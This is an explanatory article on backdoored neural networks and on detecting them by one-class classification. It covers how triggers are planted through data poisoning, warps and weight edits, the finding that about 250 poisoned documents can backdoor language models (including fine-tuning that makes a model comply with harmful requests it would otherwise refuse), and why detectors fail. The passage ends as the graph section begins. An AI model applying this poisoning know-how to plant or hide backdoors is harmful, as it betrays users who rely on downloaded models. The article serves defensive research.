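# Detecting backdoors in neural networks with one-class classification of graph embeddings

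## What is a backdoored neural network, and what can an inspector see?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program handles a set of examples well. A backdoored network has a second, hidden behaviour that an attacker has added. It does its normal job on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it does what the attacker wants instead. Many authors call a backdoor a "trojan".

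Backdoors are a problem because few people train the networks they use. Training is expensive, so a company or a hobbyist downloads a trained network from a public repository, checks that it works and puts it into service. *OCGEC* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to detect a backdoor by examining the network, without a copy known to be clean for comparison. The method turns the network into a graph, learns what the graphs of clean networks look like, and flags any network whose graph lies far from them.

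Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier, a classifier being a network that sorts inputs into classes. They first trained a network without a backdoor to sort American signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, and its average accuracy was 90.0%. They then trained a second network of the same design to classify any stop sign with a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note, as a speed-limit sign. The yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class. The second network's clean accuracy, its accuracy on signs without the trigger, was 89.3%. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants, was 90.3%. The rate was slightly higher for two other stickers, a bomb (94.2%) and a flower (93.7%), and the network with the flower backdoor was slightly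 more accurate on clean signs than the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer who tests the downloaded network on a few hundred of her own photographs measures only its accuracy on clean images. None of her photographs has the trigger sticker, so the test cannot reveal the backdoor. Retraining does not reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored network from American to Swedish traffic signs using clean Swedish data, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. The accuracy of an honestly trained network, adapted the same way, fell by only 2.5 percentage points when the sticker was added.

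The boundary between a backdoor and an ordinary defect is unclear. The American research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme on backdoor detection called TrojAI. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a network which consistently gets one kind of input wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. Detectors in the programme kept raising false alarms over plain misclassification. Networks also learn accidental shortcuts, such as expecting grass behind every cow, and an attacker can exploit these much as he would a planted trigger. A backdoor differs from a defect because somebody put it there on purpose, but an inspector cannot observe that intent directly.

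### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The usual way to backdoor a network is data poisoning. The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, copies a random fraction of the training examples, and adds the trigger to each copy. The attacker labels the copies with the target class, so that a stop sign with a sticker is labeled "speed limit", then mixes them with the clean examples and trains the network in the normal way. The network learns to read signs from the clean examples, but it also learns from the poisoned ones to output "speed limit" whenever the sticker is present.

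That second lesson must be stored in the weights. In a network for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that only detected the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. These findings are the main reason to hope that inspecting weights could work. The support they give is limited, because Gu and colleagues knew the trigger and could compare the network's activity with and without it, whereas an inspector has no such pair of inputs.

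Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, give one formula that covers most of the triggers used in detection experiments:

*x′* = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*((1 − *a*)*t* + *ax*)

Here *x* is the original input and *x′* is the triggered one. The mask *m* is 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. The formula replaces each covered pixel with a mixture of its original value and the corresponding value in the trigger pattern *t*, and leaves the other pixels unchanged. The transparency *a* sets how much of the original shows through.

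Suppose an image has four pixels, each with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A patch trigger might cover only the last two pixels and be opaque, so *a* = 0. A blended trigger might cover all four and be faint, with *a* = 0.9.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original *x* | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Pattern *t* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch on pixels 3 and 4, *a* = 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
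| Blend over all four, *a* = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

For the first pixel of the blend, the sum is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28. No pixel in a blend at this setting can change by more than 0.1, whereas a patch can turn a white pixel black. In their tests, Xu and colleagues used square patches from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels and blends with *a* between 0.8 and 0.95. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, patches succeeded on 99.65% of triggered images and the fainter blends on 89.92%.

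Some triggers do not fit the formula. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. The attacker gives each point on a coarse grid, typically 4 × 4, a small random shift, interpolates between the points to get a smooth field of shifts for the whole image, and clips the field so that no pixel comes from outside the frame. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly displaced spot in the old one. The attacker uses the same field for every image, so the trigger is that particular bend, and a detector has no fixed pattern *t* to recover.

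Ordinary poisoning was not enough here, because networks trained on warped images learned small pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. Neural Cleanse, an established detector that searches for small triggers, exposed these networks. So Nguyen and Tran added a noise mode. Alongside the 10% of examples that carry the chosen warp and the target label, another 20% carry a randomly disturbed version of the warp and keep their correct label. The network can then fit the data only by reacting to the exact chosen warp. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored network had 94.15% clean accuracy and 99.55% attack success. Human inspectors were fooled on 28% of images, against 2.6% to 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger, so the paper's subtitle is a bit strong in calling the warp imperceptible.

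The TrojAI programme added more kinds of backdoor. Some of its triggers worked only at a certain place in the picture or only in a certain colour, and others tinted the whole image like a photo filter. In text, the trigger was a word or short phrase. One family of poisoned language models answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product, often one that suited the question.

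### What the trigger makes the network do

In an all-to-one attack, every triggered input goes to the same target class, whatever it shows. In an all-to-all attack the answer depends on the true class. The usual version shifts each label by one, so that a triggered 3 reads as a 4 and a triggered 9 as a 0. The stop-sign attack is narrower than both, since it moves one source class to one target. (The term "single target" is a trap in this literature. Gu and colleagues use it for a one-source attack, Xu and colleagues for an all-to-one attack.)

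An all-to-one backdoor creates a shortcut from every class to a single target class, and an inspector can look for that asymmetry. According to Xu and colleagues, detectors that assume it fail on all-to-all backdoors, where no class stands out. To find a one-source backdoor, an inspector has to find the right trigger and try it on images of the right class. The TrojAI builders trained networks to ignore the trigger on other classes by adding it to images of those classes and leaving the labels correct.

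In a clean-label attack, the poisoner adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class. The labels are therefore correct, and a person who checks them by hand will find nothing suspicious.

An attacker can also insert a backdoor without poisoning the training set. In a parameter attack, he starts with a trained network but not its training data. He computes a trigger that the network reacts to strongly, reconstructs plausible inputs from the network itself, stamps the trigger on them and retrains the network on the result. In a latent attack, he releases a network that shows no malicious behaviour because the class he wants to target is not among its outputs. The backdoor becomes active when a user adapts the network to a task that includes the missing class. An inspector who tests the network before then will find no misbehaviour, even if she guesses the trigger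 correctly.

Attackers can also edit the weights more directly. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which plants a backdoor in a language model using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Its attack success rate is often near 100%. A backdoor can also be built into the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. The TrojAI team excluded such backdoors, reasoning that a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design. That seems reasonable for standard designs but less so for unusual ones.

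### How little poison is enough

Experiments on detectors tend to use heavily poisoned networks. Xu and colleagues draw a ratio between 5% and 50% for each backdoored network. They count added copies against the original data, so a ratio of 50% makes the poisoned copies one third of the enlarged set. Nguyen and Tran use 10%, and Gu and colleagues found 10% sufficient for digits. (Jiang and colleagues also report a figure of 50%, but that is the share of the dataset on which they trained their backdoored test networks, which is a different quantity from the poisoning rate.)

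Real attackers may need far less poisoned data. The best evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

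An attack's success seems to depend on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The same held when Souly and colleagues poisoned the later fine-tuning stage to make a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. This evidence has limits. The hidden behaviour in the models trained from scratch was just producing gibberish, which takes little learning, and the largest of these models is small by current standards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in. The TrojAI report, which is three months newer, cites work with similar findings. In that work, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data left effects that survived later safety training for three of four attack goals, and the simplest goal needed only 0.001%.

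The implications for image classifiers are less clear than the contrast between 50% and 0.00016% suggests. Xu and colleagues gave their attacker half of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 25,000 images, and poisoned copies of 5% to 50% of them, or 1,250 to 12,500 images. If the count is what matters, the detector experiments used roughly 5 to 50 times the 250 documents that sufficed for language models, which is a large but not absurd multiple. Images and documents differ, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, a network trained on 12,500 poisoned images may carry a clearer mark in its weights than one trained on 250. In that case, a detector's success on the first kind of network is weak evidence about the second, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has every reason to use as few poisoned images as will work.

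### What the inspector has to work with

Detectors differ in how much access to the network they require. Some need the network's weights and architecture, which anyone who downloads the file has. Others need only the outputs. The inspector submits inputs and reads the probability that the network assigns to each class, as a customer who rents a network over the internet can do. The detector of Xu and colleagues works this way and needs only ten queries per network. Jiang and colleagues assume access to the weights and architecture.

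Most methods also need some clean inputs. Both of these teams assume the defender has 2% of the usual training set, which is enough to train a poor network but not a good one. A stranger's network rarely comes with its full training data, and even when it does, the attacker may have removed signs of the backdoor from the data before publishing it.

An inspector's access largely determines what they can judge. Input-level detection examines single inputs while the network is in service. STRIP, for instance, overlays other images on a suspicious input and checks whether the prediction stays unusually constant, which suggests that a trigger is overriding the rest of the image. This approach can't catch anything until a triggered input arrives. Dataset-level detection searches the training data for poisoned examples, so it requires access to that data and misses attacks that change the network's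 parameters without touching the data. Model-level detection assesses the whole network before anyone relies on it. TrojAI concentrated on model-level detection because so many organisations get their networks from outside suppliers, and OCGEC attempts the same task.

An inspector might also have a trusted copy, a version of the same network that she knows to be clean. Many networks on public repositories are fine-tuned versions of a well-known original, so she can often subtract the original's weights and study what changed. Reese and colleagues report that this made detection significantly easier, which is why their test team trained networks from scratch wherever it could.

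Papers that claim to work without a clean reference can therefore mean two things. The weaker claim is that the inspector has no trusted copy of the suspect network, though she may have or train other clean networks and use them to learn what normal looks like. The stronger claim is that she has no clean networks at all and must find evidence in the suspect network itself, for example by checking whether one of its classes behaves unlike the rest. OCGEC makes the weaker claim. In its main experiments it trains 2,048 small clean networks, and what it learns about normal networks is limited to what those networks represent.

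### Scoring a detector

Most detectors produce a suspicion score, a number that should be higher for backdoored networks than for clean ones. For example, three clean networks might score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three backdoored ones 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

The standard summary is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The three backdoored and three clean networks here form nine pairs. The backdoored networks at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than all three clean ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than all but the clean network at 0.6. The backdoored network therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 89%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

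The inspector rejects a network if its score is above a decision threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean networks that she rejects.

| Threshold | Backdoored networks caught | Clean networks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All three rows belong to the same detector with the same AUC. The middle setting is the worst, since it rejects as many clean networks as the first and catches no more backdoors than the last. AUC is designed not to depend on the threshold, so it doesn't show this difference. TrojAI adopted it as its main measure because an earlier one penalized confident mistakes so severely that teams spent their time adjusting probabilities instead of improving their detectors. That was sensible for a competition, but someone inspecting a single downloaded network has to choose a threshold. If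 she has only clean networks to learn from, she can set it to reject, for example, one clean network in twenty, but she can't know how many backdoored ones will pass.

The proportion of backdoored networks also affects how many alarms are false. Test sets are usually about half backdoored. TrojAI's were, and Jiang and colleagues used 128 networks of each kind in their main tests. The proportion in a public repository is surely different. Suppose that 10 networks in 1,000 have a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 10%. It will flag 9 backdoored networks and 99 clean ones, so eleven out of twelve alarms will be false. The true proportion may be even lower than one in a hundred, since the TrojAI teams found no coordinated attacks when they ran their detectors on networks from public repositories.

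## How can a detector be trained on clean networks alone?

The most direct way to build a detector is to train a classifier on networks labelled as clean or backdoored. This can work well when someone else supplies the defender with these examples. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored networks and reported good results on many existing benchmarks.

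Someone inspecting a downloaded network has no collection of labelled backdoored networks to train on, because attackers don't release them. She would have to make her own, and for each one guess the trigger, target class and poisoning rate an attacker might use. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) calls detectors trained this way unconvincing because their strength depends on the variety of triggers in the training set.

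Modeling clean networks takes less guesswork than modeling backdoored ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) illustrates the general difficulty with cancer, which is hard to model because it is a collection of different and poorly understood mechanisms. Backdoors are similar. A yellow square, a faint blend and a slight warp can all act as triggers, but they need not change a network in the same way. An ordinary classifier relies on the members of a class resembling one another, but anomalies often don't, as *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out.

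One-class classification avoids the problem by learning what one class looks like from examples of that class alone and flagging whatever differs. The drawback, which Tax and Duin (2001) describe, is that it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit around the class. Ordinary classification uses examples from both sides to place the boundary, but here all the examples are on one side.

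### A plane or a sphere around the clean examples

Suppose the defender has reduced each clean network to a short list of numbers, so that each network is a point in space. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, enclose such points with a one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM). It draws a plane with most of the points on one side and the origin on the other, and puts the plane as far from the origin as it can. Any new point on the origin's side counts as an anomaly. For *n* training points *x*ᵢ, the method solves:

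minimise ½‖*w*‖² − *ρ* + (1/*νn*) Σ *ξ*ᵢ, subject to *w*·*φ*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *ρ* − *ξ*ᵢ and *ξ*ᵢ ≥ 0

Here *w* is the direction perpendicular to the plane, and *ρ* sets the plane's offset from the origin. The slack *ξ*ᵢ measures how far training point *i* falls on the wrong side of the plane, and the parameter *ν*, between 0 and 1, controls the penalty on slack. The function *φ* maps each point into another space, where the method fits the plane.

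Without *φ*, the origin would be an arbitrary point to separate the data from. The method never computes *φ* directly. It needs only a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two points. The common Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. At the solution, *w*·*φ*(*x*) is a weighted sum of the similarities between *x* and some of the training points. A point unlike all of them has a sum near 0, which puts it on the origin's side of the plane.

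*Support Vector Data Description* (SVDD), by Tax and Duin, replaces the plane with the smallest sphere that holds most of the training points. With a Gaussian kernel the two methods are equivalent, as Weinstein (2009) explains in *Support Vector Novelty Detection*. Every point is equally similar to itself, so all the mapped points lie at the same distance from the origin, and a plane and a sphere can separate the same points from the rest. The sphere is easier to picture, and OCGEC adapts that version.

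With centre *c* and radius *R*, and leaving out the mapping, the soft-boundary objective is:

minimise *R*² + (1/*νn*) Σ max(0, ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*‖² − *R*²)

The first term penalises a large sphere. The second penalises each training point outside the sphere by its squared distance from the centre minus *R*². A small *ν* gives the second term more weight, so the sphere grows to include more of these points.

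For example, an inspector might have five clean networks, A to E, each described by two numbers, and fix the centre at their mean, (3, 3). The inspector then wants to judge a sixth network, T.

| Network | Position | Squared distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 2 |
| B | (2, 3) | 1 |
| C | (2, 4) | 2 |
| D | (3, 3) | 0 |
| E | (6, 3) | 9 |
| T (test) | (5, 4) | 5 |

The objective changes slope only at radii where the sphere's surface passes through a training point, so only those radii need to be tried. The penalties are divided by 0.4 × 5 = 2 when *ν* = 0.4, and by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 when *ν* = 0.1.

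| *R*² | Outside the sphere | Objective, *ν* = 0.4 | Objective, *ν* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, E | 0 + 14/2 = 7 | 0 + 14/0.5 = 28 |
| 1 | A, C, E | 1 + 10/2 = 6 | 1 + 10/0.5 = 21 |
| 2 | E | 2 + 7/2 = **5.5** | 2 + 7/0.5 = 16 |
| 9 | none | **9 + 0 = 9** at *ν* = 0.4 is worse | 9 + 0 = **9** |

At *ν* = 0.4 the best sphere has *R*² = 2 and leaves E outside. T has a squared distance of 5, so the inspector rejects it. At *ν* = 0.1 the best sphere has *R*² = 9 and takes in E, and T passes. T is the same network in both cases, and the clean examples can't settle which verdict is right. (Classical SVDD would also move the centre, in this example towards E. The deep version below keeps it fixed.)

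The parameter *ν* is an upper limit on the share of training points outside the sphere and a lower limit on the share outside it or on its surface. At *ν* = 0.4 those shares are one in five and three in five. The limits hold because, if the sphere shrinks a little, the first term falls by the reduction in *R*², and the penalty rises by the same reduction times the number of points outside, divided by *νn*. Shrinking therefore lowers their sum as long as fewer than *νn* points are outside. An inspector who sets *ν* to 0.05 accepts that up to one clean training network in twenty will fall outside.

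### Learning the features together with the sphere

A sphere helps only if the clean examples lie close together, and raw data seldom does. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in every pixel. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, proposed Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to compute better coordinates. The network, with weights *W*, turns each input *x* into a new point *φ*(*x*; *W*), and training adjusts the weights to bring the clean examples together:

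minimise over *R* and *W*: *R*² + (1/*νn*) Σ max(0, ‖*φ*(*x*ᵢ; *W*) − *c*‖² − *R*²) + (*λ*/2) Σ‖*W*ˡ‖²

The last term sums over the network's layers *l* and discourages large weights, and *λ* sets the strength of this penalty. Ruff and colleagues alternated between adjusting the weights for five passes through the data with *R* fixed and solving for the best *R*. A simpler variant drops *R* and minimises the average squared distance from the centre. In both variants the suspicion score of a new input is its squared distance from *c*.

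The method assumes that a network can map all the clean examples to one place only by learning what they have in common. An input that lacks those common features should then be mapped somewhere else. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the objective has no term for inputs that aren't clean.

Ruff and colleagues tested one-class training on images by training on one of ten classes as normal and using the other nine as anomalies. With the simpler variant of their method, AUC on handwritten digits ranged from 88.5% to 99.7%, depending on which digit was normal. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it ranged from 50.8% for birds, about the level of guessing, to 75.9% for ships. On three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, older methods without learned features did better than all the deep methods.

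### How the sphere can collapse

The network can minimise the objective by mapping every input to the centre, which makes all the distances zero and shrinks the sphere to a point. Every test input then gets a suspicion score of zero, so the detector cannot distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and identify three ways it can happen.

Training can most easily produce a useless detector if it is allowed to move the centre, *c*. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *φ*(*x*) = *Wx*. With all the weights at zero, it sends A to E and T to (0, 0). If training also moves *c* to (0, 0), the loss is zero, its lowest possible value, but the detector cannot tell T from A to E. The defender must therefore fix the centre in advance, away from the point where a network with zero weights sends its inputs. Ruff and colleagues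 run the data through the network once before this training begins and use the average output as the centre.

Fixing the centre *c* does not stop the network from mapping every input to it if the network has bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. With *φ*(*x*) = *Wx* + *b*, training can set *W* to zero and *b* to *c*, so the network must have no biases.

It can also build a bias for itself out of a bounded activation function, the curve that each neuron applies to its total input. A sigmoid, for example, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If some feature is positive for every input, a very large weight on it drives the neuron's output close to 1 every time, and the next layer can use that constant as a bias. Ruff and colleagues therefore recommend functions with no bound other than zero, such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces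 negative ones with 0. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so it can't give the same non-zero answer to everything. (*Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives this condition the wrong way round and says that the activations should be bounded.)

These rules exclude many ordinary network designs. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two ways to prevent collapse without limiting biases and activations. One injects noise during training, and the other adds a penalty when the outputs for a batch vary too little. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes preventing collapse as a recurring question, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse first among Deep SVDD's weaknesses.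 Collapse matters for OCGEC because Jiang and colleagues recompute the centre in every round of training, which departs from the first of Ruff's rules.

### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Fitting a sphere or a plane requires points, so the defender has to turn each network into a list of numbers. OCGEC computes these numbers from the network's weights. An older detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), instead records the network's outputs on a few inputs. Xu and colleagues built one version of MNTD that trains only on clean networks and another that also trains on backdoored ones. Comparing the two versions is the most useful test of what a defender loses by leaving out the backdoored examples.

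The defender first trains shadow models, small networks that do the same job as the suspect one and serve as examples for the detector. The clean shadow models are all trained on the same data but start from different random weights. On CIFAR-10, clean shadow models trained on 1,000 images, or 2% of the usual training data, reached only 39.31% accuracy. The clean networks in the test set, which Xu and colleagues trained on a separate half of the data, reached 61.34%.

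She then runs the same ten queries through every shadow model. A CIFAR-10 network outputs ten numbers for each query, one per class, and she joins the ten outputs into a list of 100 numbers that represents the network. A much smaller network, the meta-classifier, takes this list and returns a score.

The choice of queries matters a great deal because a backdoored network responds to most inputs as a clean one would. The defender starts with ten images of random noise. Every step from a query's pixels to the detector's training loss is differentiable, so she can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the loss and adjust the queries accordingly while she trains the meta-classifier. Without this tuning, AUC dropped by up to 30%. The tuning requires the weights of the shadow models, which she has. She needs only the suspect network's outputs on the finished queries.

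In the jumbo version, the defender trains 2,048 clean shadow models and 2,048 backdoored ones. For each backdoored model, she randomly chooses a pattern, position, size, transparency, target class and poisoning rate, then applies the formula for patches and blends. She then trains the meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart, using ordinary supervised learning.

In the one-class version she trains only the clean shadow models. If *s*ᵢ is the meta-classifier's score for shadow model *i*, *m* the number of shadow models and *θ* the meta-classifier's weights, the objective is:

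minimise ½‖*θ*‖² − *ρ* + (1/*νm*) Σ max(0, *ρ* − *s*ᵢ)

The detector is a one-class SVM with a small neural network in place of the plane. A tested network counts as an anomaly if it scores below the threshold *ρ*. The defender again tunes the ten queries, but this time to fit the clean shadow models.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on five tasks: classifying handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, one-second spoken commands, Irish electricity meter records (as household or business) and film reviews. For each kind of attack they trained 256 backdoored networks and compared them with 256 clean ones trained on the same data.

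| Task and trigger | One-class AUC | Jumbo AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 61.63% | 99.77% |
| Digits, blend | 50% or below | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 63.99% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 73.77% | 95.45% |
| Speech, patch | 87.45% | 99.90% |
| Speech, blend | 85.91% | 99.83% |
| Electricity, patch | 94.36% | 98.10% |
| Electricity, blend | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 50% or below | 89.23% |

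The one-class version matches jumbo on one row and does worse on the other eight. It works very well on electricity records but does not work on film reviews.

The jumbo version had an advantage in this test because it trained on patches and blends, which the attacker also used. One-class training should hold up better against attacks the defender did not anticipate. Xu and colleagues tried three kinds of attack that were missing from the jumbo training set. In all-to-all backdoors, the wrong answer depends on the true class. Parameter attacks retrain a finished network. Latent attacks stay dormant until the user adapts the network.

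| Attack missing from jumbo's training | One-class AUC | Jumbo AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-all, digits | 97.09% | 99.95% |
| All-to-all, CIFAR-10 | 70.38% | 98.62% |
| All-to-all, electricity | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Parameter, digits | 50% or below | 99.99% |
| Parameter, CIFAR-10 | 50% or below | 98.87% |
| Latent, digits | 98.83% | 99.07% |
| Latent, CIFAR-10 | 50% or below | 92.78% |

The results are the opposite of what we would expect from the argument. The detector that relied on guesses about attacks still worked on attacks outside those guesses, while the detector that made no guesses performed at chance or below in three of the seven rows. The jumbo version also worked fairly well on triggers in unfamiliar shapes, such as an apple, a heart or a watermark, with an AUC between 96.73% and 99.93% on digits and between 89.38% and 97.57% on CIFAR-10.

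Relying on guesses about the attack is still a concern, though a smaller one. These attacks differ in detail from the guesses, but they all stamp a fixed pattern on a fixed part of the input, as the jumbo formula describes. Xu and colleagues didn't test a trigger that bends the image. They acknowledge that their formula doesn't cover every backdoor and suggest adding new kinds to the mix as they appear, but this helps only after somebody has noticed the new kind.

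Other changes reduced detection performance more. When the defender trained her shadow models on a different but similar set of photographs, the jumbo version's AUC on CIFAR-10 patches fell from 91.95% to 83.41%. When the suspect network had an architecture that none of the shadow models shared, AUC on a dogs-versus-cats task was between 81.25% and 89.84%, with only 32 test networks for each architecture.

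Most of the computation happens before the defender checks a suspect network. Training 4,096 shadow models for the digit task took about 14 hours on one graphics card, while checking a suspect network took under three milliseconds. A defender with too little computing power for that many models still gets good results from 128 shadow models of each kind.

A detector also needs a threshold. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), MNTD sets its threshold to the median score of all the shadow models. That is reasonable for the jumbo version, where half of the shadow models are backdoored. If all of them were clean, the same rule would reject half of the clean networks.

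### Why clean examples may not be enough

Xu and colleagues noted that their one-class version was sometimes worse than guessing and left the explanation to future work. An appendix to their paper may help explain it. The queries tuned for the jumbo version look like small local patterns, a bit like triggers, while those tuned for the one-class version look like handwritten digits. Xu and colleagues suggest that the one-class queries end up resembling clean inputs because the one-class objective only tunes them to fit clean networks as well as possible.

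They don't draw this conclusion, but if one-class tuning steers the queries towards clean inputs, it seems to steer them towards inputs for which a backdoored network gives exactly the same output as a clean one. This can't be the whole explanation, since the one-class version used the same tuning on speech and electricity records and did well there.

Natural variation between clean networks is another likely cause. Two clean networks trained on the same data from different random starts can have quite different weights and give different answers to an unusual query. If these differences are larger than the change a backdoor makes, distance from the centre mostly measures the harmless differences.

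Suppose each network again has two coordinates. The first reflects the random start and varies a lot. The second is 0 in a clean network and 1 in a backdoored one. The centre is (0, 0).

| Network | Position | Squared distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | (−8, 0) | 64 |
| Clean 2 | (2, 0) | 4 |
| Clean 3 | (6, 0) | 36 |
| Backdoored 1 | (−3, 1) | 10 |
| Backdoored 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Backdoored 3 | (5, 1) | 26 |

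A backdoored network scores higher than a clean one in only two of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 22%. The backdoor adds just 1 to each squared distance, and these backdoored networks happen to vary less in the first coordinate. A detector trained on both kinds would use only the second coordinate and make no mistakes.

Learned features solve only part of this problem. Clean networks differ along the first coordinate, and these differences add to the Deep SVDD loss, so training tends to shrink that coordinate. The second coordinate is 0 in every clean example and adds nothing to the loss, so the penalty on large weights will tend to remove it, along with the only sign of the backdoor.

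If a detector reliably scores below chance, an inspector who knew this could reverse its ranking and do better than chance. But she can find out only by testing the detector on backdoored networks. Xu and colleagues also report such scores as "≤50%", so a reader can't tell reversed rankings from guessing.

Some indirect evidence suggests that natural variation between networks is large. Huster and colleagues had labelled examples of both clean and backdoored networks, but they still subtracted a reference network's weights and aligned the networks with one another before classifying them, which removes differences unrelated to backdoors. The evidence is indirect because their detector uses a network's weights, while MNTD uses its outputs.

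The one-class detector scored at or below chance in the main test on the two tasks where its clean shadow models came closest in performance to the networks under test. The shadow models were worse by about 2 percentage points for film reviews and 3 for digits, compared with 16 to 22 points for the other three tasks. This pattern doesn't favour the explanation that weaker shadow models make every test network, clean or not, look abnormal, since the detector should then fail where the gap is widest. With only five tasks, though, the pattern may be coincidence.

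Jiang and colleagues later retested the one-class version of MNTD to compare it with OCGEC. Its AUC was 50% or below in 4 of 15 settings, including two of the three on film reviews, and between 81% and 89% on speech. They don't explain the pattern either. Their results are weaker confirmation than they appear, because some of their figures for other detectors on traffic signs match, to the second decimal, the figures Xu and colleagues had published for handwritten digits.

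In a more informative experiment, they kept a one-class decision rule and changed only the features. With principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, AUC was 50% or below on all three tasks they tried. With their own learned features, it was above 93% on the same tasks. The directions in which clean networks vary most probably reflect harmless differences, so the result fits the account given here. It suggests that one-class detection depends mainly on whether the features preserve what distinguishes backdoored networks from clean ones.

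Anomaly detection has the same difficulty outside of backdoors. *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (2018) observes that nearly all unsupervised anomaly detectors look for outliers and assume that these are the anomalies. Ruff and colleagues found that some outliers weren't anomalies when they trained Deep SVDD on 780 ordinary photographs of stop signs and used it to look for images that an attacker had altered. The AUC was 80.3%, and the images with the highest scores included both altered signs and unaltered ones that were badly cropped or photographed from an odd angle. In *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), more than half of the detectors did about as well as guessing on half of the datasets.

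The detector can also make the opposite error and accept a backdoored network. *Restricted Generative Projection* shows that the sphere Deep SVDD learns can contain a large region with no training examples. A backdoored network whose embedding falls in that region is classified as clean, even though it is unlike any of the clean networks used for training.

As a compromise, a defender could add a few networks they have backdoored themselves to the clean training set. Tax and Duin's original SVDD can use examples from outside the class to tighten its sphere. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* similarly extends Deep SVDD to use a few labelled anomalies, without assuming that others will resemble them.

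A defender who trains a detector on clean networks alone will probably still need to build some backdoored networks to test it. In *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) conclude that comparing anomaly detectors requires representative anomalies. They call this disturbing, because someone who has such anomalies would often do better to train on them. Training on clean networks alone keeps the defender's guesses about the attacker out of the training, but she has to make the same guesses when she builds backdoored networks to test the detector.

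## How is a neural network turned into a graph?

A detector that examines a network's weights has to put them in some order, but the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Listing all the weights layer by layer and treating the list as a point in space therefore works badly.

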